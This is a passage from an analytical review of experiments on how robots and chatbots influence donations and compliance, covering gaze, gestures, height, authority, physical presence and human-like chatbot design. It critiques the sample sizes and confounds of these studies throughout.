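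Some visitors called the robot "creepy" or "scary", particularly when the reactive version tried to make eye contact. Wills and colleagues suggest that the robot should look away at suitable moments, as people do. This might collect more money, since the stare may have driven off visitors who would otherwise have given some. But a slightly creepy robot may also draw a bigger crowd than a pleasant one.

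### Three ways to fill a bucket

Wills and colleagues suggest that the robot's reactions made it seem more like a social being and so made its eyes more effective. This is the watching-eyes explanation with a stronger cue, and it assumes each visitor became more willing to give. But a robot can also raise more money by attracting more people or by keeping them long enough to hear the appeal. The total is the number of people who stop, times the share of them who stay for the appeal, times the share of those who then give, times the average gift.

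In an invented example with gifts of £1, each of the three explanations produces roughly the totals from the campus:

| Version of the robot | People who stop | People who hear the appeal | People who give £1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reactive | 100 | 50 | 26 |
| Reactive, attracts more people | 132 | 66 | 34 |
| Reactive, holds people longer | 100 | 66 | 34 |
| Reactive, makes people more willing | 100 | 50 | 34 |

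The last three rows all put the same amount of money in the bucket. Which one is true might not matter to a charity on the first day, but it would later. If the robot merely attracts attention, any other eye-catching attraction would work as well, and the gain should shrink once regular passers-by have seen the robot a few times. Attracting people is also of little use in a queue or a waiting room, where they are already standing in front of the robot. Only a greater willingness to give would support the idea that people treat a machine as an audience for their generosity.

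### Attracting people and holding them

The best evidence that reacting to people holds their attention comes from *iCharibot* (Sarabia, 2013), which describes trials of an earlier fundraising robot with wheels and a simplified face on a screen. The trials took place outdoors in a busy part of London, over nine 40-minute sessions. According to Wills and colleagues, they compared a passive version of the robot, one that only tried to attract attention, and one that also interacted with people.

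The robot attracted 679 people and engaged 386 of them, or 57%. People stayed longer with the interactive version. The data also suggested that both attracting attention and interacting increased total donations, which fits the first two explanations well. But there were only nine sessions, or three per version if the team divided them equally, so one good street corner could have changed the ranking. Wills and colleagues point out that the interactive version changed the content of the encounter as well as the robot's behaviour. People may have stayed longer because there was more to see and hear.

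Robots can attract attention without sophisticated behavior. In July 2026, ELTE, a university in Budapest, announced the results of an experiment in which a service robot carried free sweets around public events (ELTE, 2026). Visitors noticed the robot more often than they noticed a human server, and they took the sweets from its tray faster. However, taking a sweet is easier than giving money, and the experiment compared a robot with a person rather than two ways for a robot to behave.

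Many robots that collect money are prototypes that their designers tried out without a comparison. In *Dona*, Kim, Cha and colleagues built a knee-high robot with a knitted cover and a can for coins, and let it roam a subway station and a public plaza in South Korea. The robot stopped and bowed its head when its sensor detected something within half a metre, but it couldn't distinguish people from objects. The designers hoped that people would enjoy throwing coins at it, as they do at fountains.

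The team reported that the robot caught people's attention and that people donated. But they didn't compare it with a plain donation can on the same plaza, so nobody knows how much of the money was due to the robot, let alone to its bow.

*A Study on the Appearance Design and Behavior of a Humanoid Robot* (2019) describes a more elaborate Korean robot, with a friendly appearance, video and speech recognition. It approached only one person in a group, which makes sense if people in a crowd leave the giving to others. But the researchers judged its success by surveying people who had reacted to it, so they heard nothing from those who walked past. The survey also can't show which features helped, because the researchers introduced them all together.

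### When people have already stopped

*Persuasive Robotics* (Siegel, 2009), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes an experiment at Boston's Museum of Science. Staff recruited 340 visitors, gave each five one-dollar bills and showed them to a marked spot in front of a robot about four feet tall, with an expressive face. The robot explained how it worked and asked for a donation to MIT's Media Lab, where it had been developed. Every participant had to stand there and listen to the end, so the robot's ability to attract people played no part in the experiment. Most visitors gave either all five dollars or nothing, so the total depended largely on the share of visitors who gave.

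Siegel found that visitors gave significantly less often to a robot with simple interaction than to an earlier version without it. In the first part of the study, the robot ran through a fixed sequence of movements and sentences. Visitors seemed confused or frustrated, so Siegel had the robot ask questions such as "What is your name?" and wait for a reply, although it responded the same way to every answer.

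Like the campus experiment, this study does not cleanly test contingent behaviour. The questions added content, and the two parts of the study ran one after the other. The robot also had only a female voice in the first part and mostly a male voice in the second. Among people who heard the female voice, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant (p = 0.096). The result at least suggests that any benefit from this rudimentary interaction was small.

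Siegel tested the effect of the robot's voice with 87 visitors, changing its apparent gender by switching between two recordings of human speakers. More people gave to the robot when it had the female voice, mainly because more men did. Men gave an average of $2.78 with the female voice and $1.96 with the male voice, while women gave $2.47 with the female voice and $2.61 with the male voice. These differences in the average amounts were not significant.

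Siegel used only one recording for each gender, so visitors may have responded to a particular speaker rather than to a man or a woman. The scripts also differed slightly. The female voice told visitors that any money left "in the envelope" was theirs, while the male voice didn't mention an envelope. Siegel also kept the same voice for long stretches, sometimes days, so that visitors wouldn't overhear the other one. This meant that a generous Saturday crowd would have raised donations for only one of the voices.

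The effect of a handshake depended on whether the visitor was alone. Towards the end of the performance, the robot held out its hand to some visitors, and an operator behind a curtain completed the shake when they reached for it. Of these visitors, 97% of those who had come with other people then gave money, compared with 41% of those who were alone with the robot. Without a handshake, the figure was 73% for both groups. Across both groups, 71% gave with a handshake and 73% without, so a study that reported only these averages would have missed this difference.

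Perhaps people enjoy shaking a robot's hand when friends are watching but feel uncomfortable doing it alone. But only 62 people were in the handshake group, and Siegel didn't assign them to come alone or with others, so those who came alone may have had different personalities. Staff also warned these visitors that the robot might try to shake hands and asked them to be gentle, which could have made a lone visitor nervous. Siegel measured seven outcomes and split many of them by the visitor's gender and whether they came alone, so some patterns were likely to appear by chance. The handshake result should be tested in a new experiment before anyone bases a theory on it.

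The presence of other people seems to have had a more consistent effect. Across the whole study, visitors gave more when other people were with them. In another comparison, of 82 visitors, staff drew back the curtain to reveal the operator and explained that the robot was not acting by itself. Siegel had expected this to reduce donations. They rose instead, though the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). Siegel suggests that visitors may have been responding to a request from a person, or may have given because a person could now see them. If the second explanation is right, being watched by a robot encourages giving less than being watched by a person does.

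### A robot that hugs back

*Influence of perspective taking through robotic virtual agents on prosocial behavior* (Hang, Ono and Yamada, 2022) cites a hugging robot among earlier attempts to make people more generous. The robot, built in Kyoto, was a two-metre teddy bear with motorised arms. It asked each participant for a hug. It hugged half of them back and patted them on the back, but kept its arms still with the others. After ten minutes of conversation, it asked for a donation to earthquake victims. The collection box was in another room, where an experimenter paid the participants for their time and left them alone.

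The designers mention 38 participants, but their results cover 36. Of the 18 people the robot hugged, 11 gave something, compared with 8 of the 18 it didn't hug, a difference that could easily be chance. But the hugged group gave significantly more money, even when the designers counted only the givers. So the hug seems to have raised the average gift more than the share of people who gave. In contrast, most of Siegel's visitors gave all or nothing, perhaps partly because Siegel had handed them a small sum and asked for it back a few minutes later.

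Participants may have been returning a favour, as the computers-are-social-actors account would predict, but those who got a hug didn't rate the robot more highly than the others did. The robot's ability to attract people and keep them there can't explain this result, since everyone stayed for the full ten minutes. Concern for reputation isn't a natural explanation either, because the robot was in a different room when people gave.

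The choice of comparison is a bigger problem. The other participants had agreed to hug a robot that then didn't hug them back, which might feel like a snub. If so, the experiment may show that withholding a hug reduces the money collected, rather than that returning one increases it. The designers expected a group with no hug to behave like the people whose hug went unreturned, but they didn't test this. The operator who chose the robot's replies also knew which group each participant was in, so the conversations may have unintentionally differed slightly between groups.

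Sympathy for a robot may not extend to the charity it is collecting for. Hang and colleagues showed 128 people in Japan a video in which one virtual robot shares its battery with another that has run out of power. People who watched from the viewpoint of the robot that needed help later said they would give a robot more of an imaginary 1,000 yen than people who watched from the helper's viewpoint (p = 0.029). The difference was not significant for gifts to another participant (p = 0.07). These two results are too similar to show that the sympathy was limited to robots, but they also don't establish that it increases giving to people.

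### Robots beside volunteers, and gaze beside words

A charity would usually choose between a robot and a volunteer, not between two robots. Jackson, Yam and colleagues randomly assigned Taoists to hear a sermon from the *Tao Te Ching* from either a human priest or a robot. They later reported in Scientific American that 18% of those who watched the robot circulated a flyer for the temple, compared with 30% of those who watched the human. At those rates, a robot would need two-thirds more listeners than a human to get the same number of flyers circulated. The Hungarian results suggest that a robot might attract that many at a busy event, at least while it is a novelty. But a priest has an authority that a volunteer lacks, so the robot's disadvantage could be smaller when collecting in the street.

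What a robot says when it asks for donations can also change how much people give. In an experiment that Kim, Wen and colleagues report in *The impact of different ethical frameworks underlying a robot's advice*, 61 American students each earned nine tickets in a lottery for a $50 gift card. Pepper, a commercially available humanoid robot, then encouraged them to donate tickets to fellow students in need. It told some that helping people in need is a universal moral duty, and others that they owed help to their fellow students as members of the same community.

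The median donation was four tickets after the appeal to universal duty and seven after the appeal to community. The difference only just passed a one-sided significance test, so the true gap could be much smaller. Before the students decided, the robot said it would shut down to give them privacy, and it lowered its head, so its gaze while they decided can't explain the difference.

### What to count next time

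No replication of the campus experiment appears to have come out between 2024 and 2026. The closest newer studies measure other things. *Does personality congruency drive donation intentions towards a social robot* (2024) measures what people intend to give, not what they actually give. In *Social robot persuasiveness based on gaze and proximity* (2025), participants watched videos of a small humanoid robot in a shop, and they liked it less when it came close and looked at them. That fits the complaints about creepiness on the campus, but a video can't react to the person watching it.

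A better version of the campus experiment could use the cameras the robot already had for detecting people to count how many passed, how many stopped and how long they stayed. A bucket that recorded each gift would let researchers calculate the share of people who gave and the average gift. If the reactive version attracted more people but the same fraction of them gave the same amounts, any extra money would probably come from attracting more people. If people stayed longer and more of them heard the appeal, but those who heard it were no more generous, the extra money would come from keeping people there long enough to hear it.

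These counts could still be misleading, because a livelier robot may attract a different crowd. Suppose it draws 30 extra teenagers who want to film it but have no cash. The share of givers among those who stop would fall, even if the robot made everybody else more willing to give. The robot could instead behave identically towards everyone until they stopped, and only then switch at random to the reactive or non-reactive version. Any later difference could not then be due to the robot attracting different people. Making the random choice just before the appeal would also rule out most of the effect of holding people longer.

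A third version of the robot would help separate the effect of reacting to people from the effect of moving. It would replay head movements, blinks and smiles recorded earlier, so it moved as much as the reactive version but without responding to the people nearby. If it raised as much money as the reactive version, charities could do without the cameras.

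## Do a robot's gaze, gestures and body make people follow its advice or requests?

People in a laboratory have already agreed to sit down with the robot, whereas a robot collecting for charity must first get people to stop. Laboratory researchers can therefore study the narrower question of whether the way a robot looks, moves or stands changes what people do once they are listening. In some experiments the robot gives advice, which people have a selfish reason to take if the robot may know better. In others it asks for a favour that brings the helper nothing. In both cases people must be free to refuse. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* includes this freedom in its definition of compliance, so someone who jumps out of a robot's way to avoid being hurt has not complied.

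### Gaze and gestures

*Designing persuasive robots*, by Chidambaram, Chiang and Mutlu (2012), reports an early experiment on bodily cues and advice. It used a survival-ranking task, in which people imagine they are stranded somewhere dangerous, such as a desert, and rank objects by how useful they would be. The robot suggests changes to the ranking, and compliance is the extent to which people adopt them. The task works well for studying advice because few people know whether a mirror is more useful than a raincoat, so most have no firm opinion to defend.

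The 32 participants met a robot that used bodily cues, vocal cues, both or neither. People followed its suggestions more when it used nonverbal cues, and bodily cues had a larger effect than vocal ones. If the four groups were the same size, each had only eight people, so a couple of unusually agreeable participants could have changed how the groups ranked. The bodily cues were also tested together, so it is unclear whether the robot's gestures or something else about its behaviour made the difference.

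An experiment in Singapore tested a robot's gaze and gestures separately. A small humanoid robot called Nao told pairs of listeners Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf. The researchers copied its gestures and glances from a film of a professional actor telling the story. Some pairs saw the robot use both gaze and gestures, some saw only one and some saw neither. In the versions without gaze, the robot stared at a point between the two listeners. Afterwards, listeners rated the lying boy from -3 to 3 on nine scales, such as "bad" to "good". A lower rating meant that they had absorbed the moral of the story.

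| Average rating of the liar | No gestures | Gestures |
|---|---|---|
| Robot stares between the listeners | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Robot looks at the listeners | 0.45 | 0.07 |

Overall, gaze lowered the rating from 0.61 to 0.26 (p = 0.03), and the researchers concluded that it made the robot more persuasive. But the four averages show that gaze helped only when the robot also gestured. The overall difference comes from the robot that gestured without looking at the listener, which did much worse than the others. The robot with both cues beat the robot with neither by only 0.2 points.

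The researchers suggest that listeners thought the gesturing robot was talking to the other person. But it wasn't looking at the other person either, so it may have seemed broken. It is also unclear whether the robot persuaded anyone, because every group rated the liar slightly above neutral and there was no control group that hadn't heard the story.

The manipulation check was also worrying. A quarter of the listeners the robot looked at said it hadn't looked at them, and a quarter of the others said it had. The researchers excluded these 16 of the 64 participants, which can bias a randomized comparison, but they report the same pattern with everyone included.

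Other experiments offer simpler evidence that gaze makes a robot more influential. Shinozawa and colleagues found that a robot influenced people's decisions more when it moved its eyes or head towards them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023) describes another experiment, in which a robot with eye gaze made participants feel more moral pressure and was better at getting them to donate. Gaze may therefore increase compliance, but the Singapore experiment is weaker evidence for this than its headline result suggests.

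### Distance, touch and height

Viewers of the shop videos in *Social robot persuasiveness based on gaze and proximity* disliked it when the robot both gazed at people and came close. If gaze works by putting pressure on people, coming close may have added to that pressure. The experiment measured compliance only with a questionnaire, so it can't show what shoppers would do. Viewers who thought the robot more knowledgeable, responsive and trustworthy also rated it as more persuasive, but people who like robots probably rate them highly on every scale.

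Physical contact is closer still, but it doesn't always put people off. In *The persuasive power of robot touch*, a robot asked participants whether they were interested in a course, touching some of them on the hand as it asked. Those it touched showed more interest than those it didn't, and they found the touch rather pleasant. However, expressing interest didn't commit anyone to taking the course, and some people may have done so out of politeness. Measuring whether they signed up and attended would be a harder test.

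In *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) had a robot ask for a bigger favour. Each of 44 students finished a short computer task, was told that the experiment was over and waited in an armchair for course credit. A robotic service table then rolled in with a tablet displaying an invitation to answer a 300-question questionnaire. The table had no face or voice, and a researcher drove it by remote control. The team made it either 132 or 95 centimetres tall by adding or removing a module, and kept the rest of the design and the request the same.

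Students answered an average of 132.9 questions for the short table and 80.6 for the tall one (p = 0.05), even though tall people tend to be more persuasive than short ones. Height had little effect on whether students helped, since 17 of 22 picked up the tablet from the short table and 15 of 22 from the tall one. As with donations, the number of helpers and the amount of help are separate outcomes. If the averages include students who answered nothing, those who picked up the tablet averaged about 172 questions for the short table and 118 for the tall one.

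This difference would have vanished if four students who ignored the tall table had instead answered all 300 questions. The students reported more discomfort with the tall table (2.74 on a scale from 1 to 9) than with the short one (1.87), but rated the two about equally warm and competent. Faber and colleagues suggest that people may help a robotic object because it seems cute, whereas they comply with humans who seem powerful. That would explain the result, but no human made the request in this experiment, and people may also have disliked a large object looming over their armchair.

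Height may work differently when a person speaks through the robot. Faber and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Rae, Takayama and Mutlu in which people used telepresence robots to talk with someone in another place. These operators had less authority when their robot was shorter than the person they were talking to. The right height for a robot may therefore depend on whether it is meant to seem commanding or to win small favours.

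### A robot in the room or on a screen

Most social robots never lift or carry anything, so a character on a screen could often do their job for less money. The case for giving them a body rests on the embodiment hypothesis, which *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019) describes as the idea that a physical body measurably affects how social interactions go and how people perceive them.

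In *The effect of presence on human-robot interaction*, Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues (2008) had people move books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on video. People readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it in both conditions. *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (Bainbridge, Hart and Kim, 2011) reports that people were more likely to follow an unusual request, to put books in the bin, when the robot was in the room. They also gave the robot more personal space in that condition.

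The odd request was a better test than the ordinary ones, because almost everybody will move a book from one shelf to another, which leaves little room for any cue to raise compliance. But a person who sees a robot on a screen point towards a bin may think they have misunderstood it. The team checked this by giving some viewers extra information about where the robot was pointing, and people still complied more with the robot in the room.

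Later research broadly supports the view that physical presence helps. *The benefit of being physically present*, a 2015 survey of 33 experiments, found that robots in the room were more persuasive than the same robots or virtual characters on a screen. People responded similarly to robots and virtual characters when both were on a screen. This suggests that being in the room matters much more than having a physical body somewhere else. The survey tallied only the direction of each result, so it doesn't show how much physical presence increases compliance.

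Results were less consistent in a systematic review of 54 papers on persuasive social robots, which covers research from 2005 to 2019. Robots generally persuaded people better than pamphlets, phones and other simple media did, but comparisons with virtual characters gave mixed results. A robot's body may not explain its advantage over a pamphlet, because a robot can also speak, wait for an answer and make it awkward to walk away. A virtual character can do most of that too.

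*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* tested whether a robot's physical presence affects obedience when people have a reason to refuse. Participants searched for objects in images, and when they asked to stop, a coach urged them to keep practising. The coach was a human or one of several robots, either in the room or on live video. People obeyed the robots for up to 11 minutes, but they obeyed the human for longer. Neither physical presence nor human-likeness made much difference. Being in the room may help a robot much less when people have already decided that they want to leave than when they are unsure what to do.

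### Robots that take charge

Doctors, teachers and guards get people to do things partly through their position. In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, Saunderson and Nejat (2021) tested whether a robot can do the same. Pepper, the humanoid robot from the lottery-ticket experiment, watched people do difficult attention and memory tasks and suggested changes to their answers. Pepper ran the experiment for some participants, while for others a human researcher ran it and introduced Pepper as a helper. Each group had 16 people, according to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*

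People changed their answers more often for the helper than for the robot in charge. Saunderson and Nejat suggest that participants may not have accepted a robot as a legitimate authority, may have found it domineering, or may have felt it threatened their freedom to choose (reactance). The University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* adds that men may defy authority figures more than women do. The experiment had only about 16 people in each role, too few to test a difference between the sexes reliably.

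The helper had another advantage, unrelated to authority, because a human researcher had introduced it. People may reasonably trust a machine more when a person in charge has vouched for it. Nobody vouched for the robot experimenter, and Saunderson told Popular Science that he "wasn't even in the room". A fairer comparison would have a human introduce both robots, one as the experimenter and one as the helper.

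According to OpenGov Asia, everyone did the tasks twice, once with the robot offering money for correct answers and once with it threatening to take money away for wrong ones. The robot was more persuasive when it offered rewards. Saunderson and Nejat explain this with *prospect theory*, according to which people avoid risks when they stand to gain and take them when they stand to lose. If participants saw the robot's suggestion as the safe choice, they would accept it to secure a reward but rely on their own guess to escape a penalty. This is plausible, though people may also dislike a robot that fines them. Rewards and penalties are content rather than presentation, so this result should be kept separate from the effects of gaze or height.

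Authority can also make a robot more influential. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) calls the results on the subject mixed and describes an experiment in which participants who worked with a human and a robot were more influenced by whichever had authority. Perhaps people object to a robot giving them orders when they are alone with it, but accept one with a clear role in a team.

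A robot's manners may matter more than its rank. Babel (2024) reports an online study of 335 people about a humanoid delivery robot trying to use a lift. People accepted the robot less when it gave a command than when it made an appeal, and less when it went in first than when it waited for the next ride. A command uses different words from an appeal, so part of this effect comes from content. Going in first is behaviour, but people would also be annoyed if a human courier did it.

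### Human-like robots and small first requests

The school-shooter paper also summarises research on human-like robots. In one experiment, people complied more often with a robot security guard when they perceived it as more human-like, but people inclined to obey may also have been inclined to perceive it that way. Four other studies varied human-likeness and found no significant effect on compliance. These studies are stronger evidence because they changed the robot itself instead of relying on people's perceptions, although small studies could easily have missed a modest effect.

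Human-likeness can backfire when people know that a robot is trying to persuade them. *Humans Vs. Service Robots as Social Actors in Persuasion Settings* reports five experiments on robots as sales assistants. Human-like robots that tried to persuade customers seemed less sincere, which affected customers' attitudes and behaviour. A machine that seems to have a mind can also seem to have a motive, which may be why people welcome a human-like robot as a guide but are more suspicious of it as a salesman.

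A robot can also change the order of its requests. Simply Psychology's *Compliance Techniques in Psychology* describes the *foot-in-the-door* technique, in which someone makes a small request and then a much larger one, which people find harder to refuse once they have agreed to the first. Freedman and Fraser tested it in Palo Alto in 1966. They phoned some people to ask a few questions about household products, and days later asked whether a team of men could come and list everything in their cupboards. About 53% agreed, compared with 22% of people who got only the large request.

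The foot-in-the-door technique, in which a small request precedes a larger one, is usually explained by people's desire to be consistent. If that is right, it should work better when the requester seems human, because people don't need to appear consistent to a machine. *(Un-)persuasive robots* (Boos, Schauer and colleagues, 2024) combines the technique with human-like cues in three experiments. Testing the explanation requires four groups, with a human-like and a machine-like robot each making the larger request with and without the small one first. If the human-like robot gets more agreement by the same amount in both cases, people simply prefer it. To show that it makes people care more about consistency, the small request would have to increase agreement more for the human-like robot than for the machine-like one.

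The 54-paper review lists the foot-in-the-door technique among the human strategies that also work for robots. In the opposite technique, *door-in-the-face*, a speaker makes an extreme request, expecting a refusal, and then a small one. When a robot used it, surprisingly many people agreed to the extreme request, and fewer than in the original human experiment agreed to the small one. The most obliging people may have already accepted the extreme request, leaving only less obliging people to hear the small one. This explanation is simpler than the robot being bad at the technique, though that is also possible.

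### Liking a robot and obeying it

Designers can't necessarily tell how persuasive a robot is by asking people whether they trust it. Xu and colleagues pooled 44 results on trust, from 4,147 people, and 25 results on *social presence*, the feeling of being with somebody, from 2,498 people. More human-like and natural cues increased both slightly. The average correlation was between 0.14 and 0.17 for trust and between 0.17 and 0.18 for social presence, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the differences between people.

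Movement was among the more effective cues, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.31 for trust and 0.24 to 0.30 for social presence. A human-like appearance barely increased social presence, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.08. The correlation between facial cues and social presence was much higher, at 0.69, but it comes from a single study of 24 people. When a study tested several versions of a robot, Xu and colleagues compared the most human-like with the most machine-like, so smaller design changes would probably have smaller effects.

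These averages don't include compliance, because Xu and colleagues left out five articles that measured the outcome through behaviour. This omission matters because trust and compliance often don't rise together. In the Singapore experiment, gaze and gestures changed how people rated the liar without significantly changing their impression of the robot. The 54-paper review describes a robot whose displays of goodwill encouraged people to comply. Their compliance was not correlated with how credible or likeable they found the robot, and some said in interviews that they doubted its sincerity.

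The review found that robots with more verbal and nonverbal cues are generally more persuasive, although gestures alone had only marginal effects. People also rely on a robot's advice more when the task is difficult, so robots may seem more persuasive in survival-ranking tasks than they would be in easier ones. Results on a robot's character, such as its gender or politeness, were inconsistent. More than half of the persuasive strategies borrowed from human psychology had positive effects, but this count includes marginal effects, which is a lenient standard when most of the experiments were small and few teams had repeated them.

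Peer pressure is one of the few ideas that several teams have tested in similar ways. Solomon Asch showed in the 1950s that people will often give an obviously wrong answer if everyone else in the group has given it. The first experiment that replaced the group with robots found no significant effect. Two later experiments found one, the first using robots that acted in unison and the second using a group of both humans and robots. Either the effect depends heavily on details of the setup, or the results differed by chance.

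### Small groups and new toys

Robots that run on language models make small experiments harder to interpret, because each participant hears different arguments. In a pilot study for *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots*, Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025) connected a Pepper robot to ChatGPT and had 12 people talk to it. Participants divided 100 Swiss francs among three fictional charities, 20 lessons among school subjects and 400 grams of food among five ingredients. Each time, the robot argued for the option they had given the least, and they could then change the division. They complied in 22 of 36 cases.

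For some participants, Pepper wore a jacket and glasses. For some of these, its instructions also described the outfit and told it that it was a professional adviser. The ranking of the three versions depends on what one counts:

| Version of Pepper | Times people complied | Average increase for the option it recommended |
|---|---|---|
| No clothes | 6 of 12 | 46% |
| Jacket and glasses | 7 of 12 | 22% |
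| Jacket and glasses, with instructions about them | 9 of 12 | 37% |

The robot without clothes persuaded people least often but got them to move the most resources, perhaps because of two unusual participants. Each version had only four participants, and Vonschallen and colleagues rightly drew no statistical conclusions from the differences. People asked the robot that knew about its outfit 19 follow-up questions, compared with 7 and 6 for the others, which gave it more chances to argue. If the outfit did have an effect, it could have worked by prolonging the conversations, so its total effect might differ greatly from its direct effect.

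It is also unclear how much of the overall compliance was due to persuasion. The robot usually asked for small changes, such as moving 10 of the 100 francs, and people who get a second chance may even out their choices without any advice. Compliance was highest in the food task, at 9 of 12, but that task always came last, when participants had got used to the robot. One participant followed the robot's advice all three times but said the robot wasn't persuasive at all.

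Much larger experiments would help. If gaze affects compliance about as much as social cues affect trust, with a correlation of 0.17, an experiment would need about 130 people with gaze and 130 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The experiments on survival advice, the lying shepherd, height and authority each had between 32 and 64 participants in total. Experiments of that size can reliably detect only large effects, so when they do find a small one, they usually overestimate it.

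Novelty would still be a problem in larger studies, since most people have never had a robot ask them for anything. One student who answered questions for the tall table explained, "it's a robot with a tablet that's asking questions, so why not". This curiosity can raise compliance in every group and hide the effect of a cue. It can also create an effect that won't last, if people respond to a robot's gaze because it surprises them.

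The 54-paper review found few experiments that could distinguish between these possibilities. About 87% of the studies it covered took place in a laboratory, usually with a hidden person controlling the robot, and most sessions lasted between half an hour and two hours. Only two of the field studies followed people for longer, one for six weeks and the other for six months. The review recommends inviting the same participants back several times, or at least letting them get to know the robot before the experiment begins. For example, the students who waited in the armchair could have met the service table every week for a term before it asked them for anything.

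## Does it matter whether a chatbot seems human, or is believed to be human?

A bank can make its chatbot seem more human by naming it Emma, adding a portrait and having it ask about the customer's weekend, while customers still know they are talking to software. Or it can leave the chatbot as it is and tell customers they are chatting with an employee. Both changes make the chatbot "more human", but people may react to them quite differently. For example, customers can enjoy small talk from an employee but may find it fake from a program, because a program has no interest in their weekend.

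### Human-like chatbots that nobody mistakes for people

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries talk with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI language model, and told them it was a machine. Some people got a chatbot with a human name (Alex in English), a person emoji, informal language, and replies that varied in length and speed. Others got one with a robot emoji and quick, uniform, neutral replies. Separately, the team made the chatbot either warm and empathetic, with friendly follow-up questions, or factual and focused on the task.

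The name, emoji and style raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.20 points on a five-point scale, warmth raised them by 0.18, and both together raised them by 0.39. The two effects added up, unlike in the experiment by Seeger and her co-authors, where nonverbal cues backfired when used alone.

The human-like design didn't make the chatbot seem more intelligent or competent. It also didn't increase overall trust in the chatbot, as measured by a questionnaire and a trust game, in which players decide how much money to give a partner who may not return any. The design seemed to increase trust in some countries and reduce it in others, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that its effects depend on culture.

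That conclusion may be premature. Even the ratings of human-likeness rose significantly in only three of the six countries (Brazil, Germany and the United States), but each country had only about 100 people per version of the chatbot. If the true effect were 0.39 points everywhere, samples of that size would detect it in about four of the six countries, so three is not very surprising. The differences in trust between countries are similarly uncertain until they are replicated in new samples.

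*Challenging the Benefit of Anthropomorphism on Human-AI Collaboration with AI Voice Agents* (Scott-Sharoni, 2025), a Georgia Tech doctoral dissertation, tested whether people follow a human-like machine. Its four experiments compared a very human-like voice agent with a plainly robotic one. In the first, according to Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend*, people answered trivia questions, saw the agent's answer and decided whether to change their own. The more human-like they found the agent, the more they liked it and the less often they adopted its answers.

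This is a correlation between an impression and a behaviour, and the causation could run the other way. Thinking the agent's answers were wrong might have made it seem more human. The second experiment is stronger evidence because it compared the human-like and robotic agents directly. People faced moral choices, such as what to do when a restaurant has undercharged them. They again liked the human-like agent better but followed the robotic one more, regardless of how moral the agent was.

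The third experiment used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each is tempted to let the other cooperate alone. People who played with the human-like agent cooperated less as the game went on, and retaliated against it even when this lowered their own score, while those who played with the robotic agent stayed steady. Players weren't following advice, so the experiment isn't evidence about compliance. But it counts against Nass and Moon's idea that a few crude cues are enough to bring out social behaviour, because the robotic voice didn't provoke the same retaliation.

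Labelling a machine male or female can also make people treat it worse than they treat a person. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) found that participants exploited AI agents labelled female, and distrusted AI agents labelled male, more than they did humans with the same labels. People apparently applied their stereotypes about men and women to the machines, with less restraint than they showed towards humans.

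Scott-Sharoni's last experiment put people in a simulated self-driving car. They again preferred the human-like agent, but whether they complied depended on the agent, its driving style and the situation on the road. Georgia Tech's summary, that human-like AI was less effective in all four experiments, is therefore too simple. Neither the university's article nor the dissertation's abstract gives sample sizes or the size of any difference, so the differences could be small or large. The two agents differed in social intelligence as well as human-likeness, so the results can't be attributed to any single cue.

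Scott-Sharoni's explanation is *automation bias*, the tendency to see machines as more objective than humans, which is similar to the machine heuristic. A human-like agent may lose some of that advantage, and may also raise expectations of social skill that it can't meet. This explains the trivia results well but the moral choices less well, since few people regard moral choices as a kind of calculation. *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks* (Hedrih, 2023) reports an experiment in which people conformed more to an AI when counting things and more to a human when interpreting images. If the same pattern held here, the human-like agent should have done better with the restaurant bill than with the trivia. But Scott-Sharoni compared two machines, and a machine that imitates a person may seem less objective without gaining a person's moral standing.

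Another possibility is that a moderately human-like agent would have done better than either extreme, which testing only the extremes could not show. Reani and colleagues describe a banking experiment in which perceived risk did not rise or fall steadily as an agent looked more human.

In a Japanese experiment, people on average conformed no more to three AI advisers with a human-like style than to three plain ones. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 348 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet their date again. Participants made a first guess, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then made a final choice. Every adviser was right 70% of the time. In some of the tasks, participants found the three human-like advisers more useful than the three plain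 ones.

People did respond to what the advisers said. They relied on the advisers too much when all of them agreed, and a single dissenter reduced the pressure to go along. However, the test of human-likeness compared plain advisers from the team's first study with human-like ones from its second. Unless the two studies ran at the same time and participants were randomly assigned between them, the two groups may have differed too.

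### Chatbots that call the user "honey"

Human-like behaviour doesn't always make a machine seem more likeable, or even more human-like. In *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write 2,240 conversations, playing both the user and the chatbot. In most of them, the chatbot showed one of 13 "companionship behaviours", such as validating the user's feelings, claiming emotions or a body of its own, professing a personal bond, or using endearments like "dear" and "honey". In the control conversations, it showed none of these behaviours.

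A representative sample of 628 Americans then rated the conversations, followed by 3,646 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria. Companionship behaviours made the chatbot less likeable and less trustworthy in both samples, and less human-like in the larger one. Women and older people reacted more negatively than others. The drop in human-likeness makes some sense, since it would also be strange for a person to call a stranger "honey" when answering a factual question.

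Anthis and colleagues point out that the raters were reading someone else's conversation. Affection aimed at another person can be embarrassing to overhear, and a lonely user might have welcomed the same words. The raters also received no advice or request, so the experiment can't show whether these chatbots would be less persuasive. But it does suggest why people preferred the human-like agent at Georgia Tech but not these companions. "Human-like" can describe both a natural way of speaking and a declaration of love, and there is no reason to expect people to react to them the same way.

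### One author, two labels

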